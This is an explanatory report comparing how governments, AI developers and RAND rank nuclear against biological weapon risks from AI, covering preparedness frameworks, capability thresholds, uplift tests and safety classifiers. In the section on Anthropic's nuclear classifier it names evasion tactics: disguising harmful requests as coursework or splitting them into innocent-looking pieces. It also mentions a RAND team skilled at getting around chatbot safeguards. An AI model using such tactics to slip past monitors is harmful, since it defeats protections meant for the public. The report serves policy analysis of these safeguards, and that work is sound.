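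Asked whether the government had defined a threshold of dangerous AI capability that would make it act, Narayan named the departments responsible but did not say whether they had set one. The institute's public list of test areas therefore cannot be taken as the whole government's view.

### China's framework

China's published framework treats the weapons more equally. The first version, from September 2024, addresses them partly by barring developers from training AI on sensitive data from high-risk fields such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024).

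The second version came out a year later, on 15 September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) explains that it was written under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and that the framework was updated because AI had advanced so quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that this version discusses catastrophic risks in more depth, including "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Loss of control here means that dangerous knowledge spreads beyond existing restrictions, which could happen even if the AI did exactly what its users asked.

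According to the explanation quoted in China Daily, developers train models on broad data that may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems also have retrieval tools, which find relevant documents for the model to use in its answer. Without effective controls, extremists or terrorists could use these abilities to learn about the weapons and even to design, make and use them.

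The list puts nuclear weapons first, but the order is unlikely to be a ranking. The first framework used the same order, and neither version appears to explain it. The list also includes missiles, which are mainly a way of delivering other weapons, so it looks more like a set of arms control categories than an order of concern. It omits radiological weapons, with no sign that they were judged less dangerous.

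The framework's explanation also gives no reason to rank nuclear weapons lower. A model can learn the basic science of all three kinds of weapon, and a retrieval tool can search for documents on any of them. The passages in China Daily describe how AI could spread knowledge but do not compare how hard it is to obtain each weapon's materials. China has therefore identified nuclear misuse as a serious AI risk without publicly saying whether it is larger or smaller than biological misuse.

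### Government work in 2026

No government appears to have published an assessment in 2026 that compares the four weapons as AI risks. The House committee's paper and Narayan's answer, both from January, describe who does what. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, a detailed paper written for the US Congress, discusses measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. It covers only biology, so it doesn't show whether lawmakers should worry more about biological weapons than nuclear ones.

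If civilian testers and NNSA measured the uplift that AI gives people in the same way, officials could at least compare how much AI helps with similar tasks for different weapons, though the nuclear results might remain classified. In late 2026 NIST published a draft on how to evaluate uplift, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

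## Why did OpenAI move nuclear and radiological threats to a lower category?

OpenAI has documented a change in its ranking more fully than any other AI developer. In December 2023 it placed biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological threats in a single category of risks to measure. In April 2025 it kept biological and chemical threats in its top category and moved nuclear and radiological ones to a lower category for further study. Its main reasons were that a nuclear weapon is very hard to build and that nobody can fully study the subject without classified information. The second reason fits OpenAI's own rules better, so the move is only weak evidence that the company found the nuclear risk to be low.

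### December 2023: one category for all four weapons

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was the first version of the company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities to test for and how to respond to them. It tracked four categories of risk: hacking, persuasion, models acting on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Each category had four risk levels, and a model's level after safeguards determined whether OpenAI could release it or keep developing it.

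| Level | What the model can do for someone seeking a CBRN weapon | What OpenAI could do with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Help about as much as a textbook or search engine | Release it |
| Medium | Make it easier for an expert to create a known threat | Release it |
| High | Help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or enable someone with basic training to create a CBRN threat | Develop it further but not release it |
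| Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, enable anyone to create a known one, or make one with connected tools and no human help | Stop developing it, except to make it safer |

All four types of weapon shared these levels, so a model could in principle reach High through nuclear help alone, but the levels suited biology better. OpenAI's example of basic training was an introductory biology course, and its example of a highly dangerous new threat was one comparable to a "Class A" biological agent, a US label for agents that spread easily and kill a large share of their victims. Nuclear help would rarely have reached High, because the model had to enable someone to create the threat. Advice alone does not supply fissile material, so a model could have explained bomb design clearly and stayed below that level.

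OpenAI already distinguished between CBRN threats when it explained the High level. It wrote that enabling people with basic training to create them called for drastic action, "especially for biological and chemical risks", because the materials for those weapons were easier to obtain. The *International AI Safety Report* gave much the same reason for its own ranking 13 months later.

The shared category is also weak evidence of how OpenAI compared the dangers. The company wrote that it had grouped some risks for efficiency and to keep the list short, and it called its levels speculative. It had looked for the smallest set of warning signs that would cover any AI catastrophe it could reasonably envision. That includes a nuclear attack planned with AI's help, even if such an attack is very unlikely.

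The framework included a sample scorecard with invented results. In it, specialists and students in nuclear and radiological fields did no better with GPT and a search engine than with the search engine alone, and the same was true in biology and chemistry. OpenAI later had nine radiological and nuclear experts question a version of its o1 model that had no safety training, so the company could do at least some nuclear testing.

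### April 2025: five criteria and two categories

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the first version and introduced five criteria for a "Tracked Category". To qualify, a capability must create a risk that meets all five.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | It is possible to identify how advanced AI could lead to severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm |
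| Severe | The harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Net new | The same people could not do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it from following |

OpenAI kept biological and chemical capabilities as a Tracked Category, alongside cybersecurity and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). It made nuclear and radiological capabilities a "Research Category", its term for areas that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all the criteria for a Tracked Category. It dropped persuasion from the framework because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. It kept nuclear threats in the framework, so it evidently did not doubt their severity.

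The category affects what OpenAI must do before a release. OpenAI measures Tracked Categories at every major release and must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches a threshold. For biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold when it enables a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, to create a known threat. One way a model can reach the Critical threshold is by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Nuclear and radiological capabilities have no thresholds. OpenAI promised to work out how such threats might arise, develop ways to measure them and publish summaries where feasible.

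If a model showed worrying nuclear ability, OpenAI said it might strengthen safeguards and consider further action in consultation with the US government, taking account of the rules on classified information. Its planned response for another Research Category, AI that can copy itself and survive without human help, is to make it a Tracked Category. OpenAI did not mention that option for nuclear threats, perhaps because it publishes test results for Tracked Categories and nuclear results might have to stay secret.

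In the meantime, OpenAI still built safeguards to stop its models from helping people make weapons and tested whether the models refused requests for that help. The tests measure whether a model will help, but not how useful its help would be to someone who got around the refusal.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the new Research Categories, including the nuclear and radiological one, but calls for firmer commitments on security.

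### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI acknowledged that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but wrote that the expertise needed to make a working weapon is substantial and classified. It also pointed to physical barriers, including the need for fissile material and specialised equipment. It argued that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context" because of the resources required and the legal controls on information and equipment.

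Secret expertise and scarce materials are reasons to think the risk is low, but the difficulty of studying the subject only explains why OpenAI might not know how large the risk is.

The same obstacles existed in December 2023, when OpenAI was tracking nuclear threats. Fissile material was just as hard to get then, and weapon design was just as secret. OpenAI cited no test result when it explained the 2025 decision, but it had changed its rule for choosing which risks to track. In 2023 it wanted to cover every catastrophe it could reasonably envision, but by 2025 it also required a risk to be measurable and new.

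OpenAI's reasons are all about nuclear weapons, although a dirty bomb needs no fissile material. It moved radiological threats along with nuclear ones and wrote that it would research nuclear risks first because it expected them to be much more severe.

### How nuclear threats fare against the five criteria

OpenAI has not published a criterion-by-criterion assessment of nuclear threats. The analysis below applies OpenAI's definitions to a nuclear explosion in a city.

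**Severe.** Nuclear weapons clearly meet this criterion, since a single explosion could kill far more than a few thousand people.

Nuclear weapons also meet the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, because the blast does its damage within seconds and nobody can undo it. They arguably fit this criterion better than biological weapons do, since a pandemic takes time to spread and governments have some chance of containing it.

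Whether nuclear threats meet OpenAI's plausibility criterion is open to dispute. OpenAI asks only for an identifiable path from AI to the harm, and such paths are easy to describe. A group might steal fissile material and rely on a model for engineering advice, or a government that already had the material might use a model to finish a weapon sooner. If OpenAI required a reasonably likely path, nuclear threats would be more likely to fail the criterion, because most groups could not get the material. OpenAI's description of the nuclear category includes help with "access to a nuclear threat", but does not explain how a model could provide that.

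The United States built nuclear weapons by 1945 without AI, and other governments have done so since, so a government's bomb would count as a net new risk only if AI put it within reach of a country that could not otherwise have built one, or made it much cheaper. A terrorist group's bomb would certainly be new, but the group is much less likely to have fissile material. The people AI could most plausibly help are thus often those who could have succeeded without it. This is less true in biology, where a novice may be able to get the materials and mainly lack the skill.

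The **measurable** criterion is the one most clearly in doubt. OpenAI can test a model on public nuclear physics, but good answers would be only a weak sign that it could help build a working weapon. Judging that requires classified knowledge of what works. The criterion allows OpenAI to adopt other people's tests, and the White House had told NNSA to develop some in 2024. But OpenAI would then depend on a government agency to test each release and might not be able to publish the results.

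OpenAI's general description of Research Categories supports this reading. OpenAI wrote that these areas either need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, or do no direct harm but could weaken safeguards against other risks. Nuclear weapons do direct harm, so only the first description can apply. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the change, similarly describes Tracked Categories as established areas with mature tests. OpenAI therefore seems to have moved nuclear threats mainly because it could not measure them well, although it may also have doubted that AI could help anyone overcome the physical barriers.

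### May 2026: the Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, which explains how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its earlier policy, the Preparedness Framework, "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats back under one heading, as one of four "systemic risks". The definition covers accidents as well as attacks, and help with acquiring materials as well as with designing weapons. It also has a much lower threshold for harm, including incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

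OpenAI's three tiers of CBRN capability are narrower than the CBRN label. A Tier 1 model adds little to public information or gives experts minor help. A Tier 2 model enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat. A Tier 3 model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, such as a new biological agent, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. OpenAI took Tiers 2 and 3 almost word for word from its High and Critical thresholds. Neither tier describes a model that gives someone substantial help in building a known type of nuclear weapon.

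OpenAI explained this largely by repeating its reasons from 2025. It also wrote that it "principally" builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, which comes close to stating a ranking. It promised to keep researching nuclear and radiological risks and consulting national security experts, but that passage includes no findings from the 13 months since the earlier document.

OpenAI handles uncertainty differently for biological and nuclear threats. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. In biology, uncertainty has led OpenAI to add safeguards. It cannot take the same precaution for nuclear threats because it has no threshold for them, and uncertainty is part of the reason it has not set one.

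### High capability in biology

OpenAI has applied this precaution to its recent models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with three models in July, treats all three as High capability in biology and chemistry. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does the same for a more powerful model released in September, and reports results from four tests of laboratory skills that a novice would need. OpenAI set the thresholds for most of these tests at roughly the score that the best fifth of human experts reached.

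| What the test covers | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge about creating biological threats | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

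OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Astra passed three of the four thresholds this way, but only two on its actual answers. OpenAI also thinks two of the tests may now be too easy to be informative. It called the High rating precautionary and said further laboratory studies might change it. Astra did not reach the Critical threshold on any of the four newer tests for that level.

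All eight tests are biological. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones and uses the biological results to rate both.

The High rating requires safeguards beyond training a model to refuse. OpenAI runs monitors that check conversations as they happen and can block an answer, and it may restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help. Vetted research organisations can apply for some of the help that the monitors would otherwise block. The monitors look for biology, chemistry and hacking, but not nuclear weapons, so the lower category appears to affect protection as well as testing.

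### Nuclear testing in the latest system cards

The sections of the GPT-6 Astra card that apply the Preparedness Framework cover only the three Tracked Categories. OpenAI reports no nuclear or radiological tests there for Astra, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, the last two of which it added to the card later in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, again lists capability assessments for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but none for nuclear threats. Both GPT-6.2 models have a High rating in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI or the US government may have tested these models for nuclear risks without publishing the results.

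OpenAI's categories may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The immediate cause was concern about hacking, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version as the current framework, and the GPT-6.2 card used the same three Tracked Categories in November.

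## How do Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers rank them?

Anthropic puts biological weapons first and has explained why. Its safety policy set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons until February 2026, when the company rewrote them to cover only chemical and biological ones. Google DeepMind's framework covered only biological weapons among these four in 2024, but now names them all. Amazon has a single threshold for all four. The three developers disagree about whether nuclear weapons need a threshold, but all have always included biological weapons.

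### Anthropic's thresholds before 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call the policy the first framework of its kind and count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as a group. A model reached the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, produce or deploy such a weapon. The higher threshold, which Anthropic added in March 2025, was for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

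The wording treated the four types of weapon alike. But, as with OpenAI's first framework, a model was unlikely to reach the lower threshold by helping with nuclear weapons, because advice does not supply fissile material. The higher threshold suited nuclear weapons better, because a state might be able to produce the material and lack only some of the engineering knowledge.

### The safeguards for Claude Opus 4

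In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this as a precaution, because the company had not established that the model crossed the lower CBRN threshold but could no longer rule it out.

Anthropic's concern was based largely on biological evidence. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had improved on tasks used as proxies for biological weapons work but stayed well below the threshold. Opus 4 did better still, including on tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers told Anthropic that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic kept the lower level of protection for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside Opus 4.

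Some of the new protections made the model harder to steal, and others made it harder to misuse. The protections against misuse were mainly classifiers, AI systems that check questions and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also named chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic was considering whether to extend them to those threats.

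Anthropic did not publish details of the attacks it had in mind, for fear of encouraging them. But *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, imagining someone who tries to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu". The article criticises Anthropic because it had promised to define the next level of protections before it needed the current one, and had not publicly done so.

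### Why Anthropic puts biology first

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) gives two reasons for focusing on biological risk. The first is that a virus could spread far beyond its original target, which sets it apart from weapons with more local effects. The second is that cheaper biotechnology may have lowered some of the material barriers that used to protect people. Anthropic cites standard kits of laboratory ingredients, easy access to common equipment, and the falling cost of made-to-order DNA.

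The argument about spread is strongest for ranking biological weapons above chemical and radiological ones, which harm only the people and places they reach directly. It also distinguishes contagious pathogens from toxins and from diseases that do not pass between people. The comparison with nuclear weapons is less clear-cut. A pathogen may fail to spread, whereas a nuclear explosion in a city could kill an enormous number of people without spreading. A nuclear attack could also lead to retaliation, which would extend the harm far beyond the original target. Anthropic does not discuss this, and does not mention nuclear weapons when it gives its reasons.

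The argument about materials distinguishes biology from nuclear weapons more clearly. It resembles the reasons in the International AI Safety Report and OpenAI's framework, except that Anthropic describes a change over time. If biological materials are getting easier to obtain while AI makes the know-how easier to obtain, two barriers are falling at once. Nothing in the argument implies that fissile material has become easier to get. The trend in biology could partly reverse, for instance if companies that make DNA screened orders more thoroughly.

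Anthropic sums up its case as a combination of "high consequences and increasing plausibility", which is close to the idea of AI-added expected harm, but it doesn't quantify the consequences or the plausibility. It describes AI-assisted biological attacks as a low-probability, high-impact risk and says its own staff disagree about how large the danger is.

Anthropic wrote that it had concentrated its early tests and safeguards on biological weapons because of the potential consequences, so convenience is not the only explanation. This stated priority for biology is stronger evidence of the company's view than the number of tests it runs. Anthropic did not rank chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons against one another.

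### Nuclear testing with NNSA

Anthropic was publicly doing more on nuclear risk than most of its competitors. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024. Specialists red-teamed the model, trying to get it to reveal information that could help someone develop nuclear weapons. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025.

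The tests took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such a setting. It did not disclose the findings, but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

Anthropic's partnership with NNSA began six months before the White House told the agency to develop tests for nuclear risks from AI models. Anthropic could do much of its biological testing with outside specialists and published benchmarks, but to test for nuclear risks it needed an agency that already had access to classified information.

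### The nuclear classifier

After a year of red-teaming, Anthropic and NNSA worked with the Department of Energy's national laboratories to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*, dates the announcement to the week before 25 August 2025.

NNSA could not show Anthropic its classified knowledge, and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations. NNSA therefore drew up a list of warning signs at a classification level that it could share, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test the classifier, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless, from examples NNSA provided. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic refined the system, and they repeated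 the cycle.

In this preliminary test the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful queries and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

Harmful queries must have made up about 73% of the test. There were no false alarms, so every wrong label was a harmful query that the classifier had missed. These misses were 3.8% of the whole test and 5.2% of the harmful queries, and 3.8 ÷ 5.2 is about 0.73. Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare, so harmful queries would be a tiny proportion of what real users send.

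That difference matters most for false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that the test included about 80 harmless prompts. Even if the classifier flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could be 3% or so. Now suppose the true rate is 1% and the classifier checks a million conversations, 100 of them harmful. It would catch about 95 of the harmful ones but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

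In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught deliberately worrying prompts sent to Claude by some of its own red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was running. Anthropic does not give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for real traffic.

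The 94.8% figure has limits too, because it comes from artificial prompts that Anthropic describes as clear examples of harmful and harmless requests. A capable attacker would try to make a harmful request look like coursework or split it into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic also does not say whether the final score came from new prompts or from ones it had already used to improve the classifier, which would inflate the score.

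The test measures only whether the safeguard classifier can recognise dangerous questions. Even a perfect score would be almost no evidence of the size of the nuclear risk, because the test doesn't measure how useful Claude's answers are or whether the person asking could get fissile material.

### Why guard against a risk ranked lower?

A developer can rank nuclear misuse below biological misuse and still have reason to guard against it. A very severe outcome can justify a safeguard even when AI adds little to its likelihood, as long as the safeguard is not too burdensome. Anthropic built the classifier, which suggests that it thought the nuclear risk was above zero.

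It is harder to tell whether the classifier was cheap, because Anthropic has published no costs and the project followed a year of testing by government specialists in a secure facility. It was probably cheap to run, since Anthropic described it as an experimental addition that monitored a percentage of Claude traffic. NNSA had also supplied the expertise that would have been hardest to buy.

The nuclear filter also inconvenienced few customers, because few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with nuclear weapons. By contrast, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model, with almost all biology queries blocked, because dangerous tasks can look like ordinary research. This was a serious loss for biologists. A company's willingness to accept such a loss is better evidence of how seriously it takes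 a risk than a filter that few customers will notice.

Anthropic may have had other reasons for the nuclear work, such as the legal restrictions on information about weapon design. Axios also noted that AI companies were competing for government contracts at the time, and a partnership on nuclear secrets probably helped Anthropic's reputation in Washington. NNSA may also have found something alarming in its tests, and the classifier may have been the response. The findings are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency found anything alarming.

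The safeguards a developer describes can also differ from those it applies. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. This left a large gap for eleven months in its protection against the threat it ranked highest. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in a risk report in August 2026.

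### February 2026: nuclear weapons leave the thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February. It replaced the CBRN thresholds with two that mention only chemical and biological weapons.

| Threshold | Who gets help | What the help leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel weapons (CB-1) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
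| Novel weapons (CB-2) | Stronger groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | Chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published earlier that month, still described the older policy.

Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave no reason for dropping nuclear and radiological weapons. They suggest the company may now think these risks are unlikely to result in catastrophic harm. The policy's definition of a catastrophe partly supports this, since it covers threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and one terrorist bomb might not meet it. But nearly any chemical attack would also fall short of that definition, and Anthropic kept chemical weapons in the policy. If Williams and Freund are right, the company must also have considered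 likelihood and how few people could get the materials.

Another possibility is that Anthropic concluded, as OpenAI did, that nuclear risk is too hard to measure outside government. A company that relies on NNSA to test its models for nuclear risk, and cannot publish the results, would struggle to show whether a model had crossed a nuclear threshold. Anthropic has not said this either.

The rewrite also removed the threshold for state weapons programmes, under which nuclear help was most plausible. A new threshold for AI that can automate the work of top research teams may partly replace it, because Anthropic lists "weapons development" as an example of a field in which fast progress could threaten international security. For now, though, Anthropic's tests for this threshold measure only the ability to speed up AI research.

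Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protections, so the change in the thresholds does not mean that it stopped guarding against nuclear misuse. Three smaller revisions followed, and Anthropic's summaries of them do not mention nuclear weapons. The last, version 3.3 in May 2026, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework still covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company published it in December 2025 to meet the requirements of SB 53, a Californian law on AI safety. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with creating or releasing any of the four. Because the law requires Anthropic to address them all, their inclusion doesn't show how the company ranks them. Its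 voluntary policy is a better guide because Anthropic chooses what to include there.

### What Anthropic tested in 2026

Anthropic's system cards changed along with the policy. The Claude Opus 4.5 card still had a heading for CBRN risks, but the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 had one for chemical and biological risks. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

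Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reaches the same two conclusions. The two names refer to one model with stricter and looser safeguards. All five automated weapons tests are biological. The three on known weapons gave these results.

| Test | Level Anthropic considers notable | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on acquiring a pathogen | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
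| Solving problems in virology experiments | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

Anthropic plans to drop the DNA test because it doubts that the scores reflect whether the designs would work.

The assessment covers chemistry only in the part that relies on human experts. Two chemistry specialists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it zero out of four. The biologists' median score was two, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. These are too few opinions to tell whether AI helps more with chemical or biological weapons. The card has no section on nuclear or radiological weapons.

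Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which documents actual misuse, covers seven kinds of harm. These include biological misuse and conventional weapons, but not nuclear weapons.

### Google DeepMind's wider framework

Google DeepMind began with the narrowest weapons coverage of the three companies. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, biosecurity was the only weapons-related subject with a "critical capability level", its term for a capability threshold. Version 3.1, which the company dates to 17 April 2026, has a heading for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse in its place.

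*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that version, explains that the framework also added an earlier stage, called a "tracked capability level". When a model reaches this level, it receives a proportionate assessment and safeguards before the risk becomes critical. This could be useful for nuclear threats, where a model might become a good source of technical knowledge long before it could help anyone overcome the shortage of nuclear material.

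Google DeepMind groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under one heading, which doesn't show how it compares them, but its method could produce a ranking. In a report on its Gemini 3 Pro model, the company says it looked for scenarios in which the model could help an attacker enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. It based its estimates on published research, case studies, surveys of experts and its own staff's judgement, and used them to decide which scenarios mattered most.

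This comes closer than any other developer's published method to calculating the expected harm that AI adds. Google DeepMind warns that the estimates are highly uncertain because there is so little historical data. That problem is worst for nuclear weapons, which no terrorist group has ever used, so an estimate for them has to rest almost entirely on judgement about how someone might get fissile material.

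Google DeepMind's best-known warning about weapons came in 2025, when the technical knowledge of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early-warning alert. The company sets these alerts below the critical level to give itself time to respond, so the alert meant that the model might be approaching that level, not that it had reached it. The alert concerned chemical and biological risk, according to the later and more specific of two descriptions by the International AI Safety Report team.

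### How the frameworks compare

Of the four developers below, only Google DeepMind and Amazon set a threshold for all four types of weapon. Amazon has published the broadest tests, in the study by Gupta and colleagues.

| Developer | Weapons named | Weapons with a threshold | Published test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy since February 2026) | Chemical, biological | Chemical, biological | Mostly biological, some chemical |
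| Google DeepMind (version 3.1) | All four | All four, under one heading | Early warning for chemical and biological risk |
| Amazon | All four | All four, in one phrase | All four |
| OpenAI (Preparedness Framework) | All four | Chemical, biological | Mostly biological |

Meta, Microsoft and xAI also have safety frameworks. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists them among twelve developers with published policies in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic reviewed METR's collection in July 2025 and found that every framework referred to biological risk in some way. That makes biology the only weapons risk that all these companies mentioned, but it does not show how any of them ranked nuclear weapons.

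Developers also discuss nuclear risk through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* also covers radiological threats, and gives attacks on sites that process nuclear or radioactive materials as an example of misuse. These sites already hold the material, so the difficulty of acquiring it, which is the main reason for ranking nuclear threats low, would offer much less protection against such an attack. The forum says it will publish anything from this work only after careful expert review, because publishing could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it.

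## How do RAND and other research institutes rank them?

RAND, a US research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, has not settled on one ranking of AI weapons threats. The order depends on the question its researchers asked. Their experiment on planning attacks covered only biological weapons. When they asked whether AI could cause human extinction, they found pathogens a more plausible route than nuclear war. In a broad review of global catastrophes, they concluded that AI adds to the risks of both nuclear war and pandemics, but did not say which it adds to more.

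The most detailed comparison of weapon types comes from outside RAND, in Bajema and Zarka's *Revolution or Evolution?* (2025). Bajema and Zarka expect AI to change biological and chemical weapons development more than nuclear weapons development. They also argue that the focus on biology may be distracting from equally serious nuclear risks.

### RAND's test of biological attack planning

RAND's final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024), compared the plans of people who had a chatbot with those of people who did not, to test whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. According to TechRound, RAND's preliminary findings in October 2023 were that AI models could give guidance that "could assist in the planning and execution of a biological attack", but had not produced explicit instructions for making a weapon.

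In the main experiment, 12 teams of three people played attackers. RAND wrote four scenarios, including one about a doomsday cult and another about a private military company, and gave each to three teams. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed chatbots from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan.

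Four experts in biology and four in security graded the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored the plans separately, then met for two days. At the meeting, the experts who had given a plan its lowest and highest scores explained their reasons, and everyone scored it again. RAND combined each plan's biology and operations scores by multiplying them and taking the square root, which penalises a plan that is weak in either. One team scored 4.5 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its combined score was about 2.4, compared with an ordinary average of 2.9.

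| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and chatbot A | Internet and chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one. If the chatbots had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. None of the plans reached the "satisfactory" range, which starts at 7. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of a biological attack.

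The word "measurably" matters because 12 teams are too few to detect a modest effect. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the 95% range for the chatbots' effect between 1.2 points worse and 0.8 points better. Amazon's researchers later set their threshold for material uplift at a tenth of the rating scale, and RAND's experiment could have missed a benefit of about that size. Walsh (2024), in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on the limitations of such studies, quotes a stronger version of the conclusion, that large language models "do not increase the risk", which the experiment could not show.

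The teams' own abilities seemed to matter more than the chatbots. RAND added three teams outside the main comparison, all with a chatbot. Two had little experience of biology or AI and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of any team. But only four experts graded its plan, which did not go through the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded from the chat logs and conversations with the team that it had done well by reading scientific papers carefully, not by using the chatbot.

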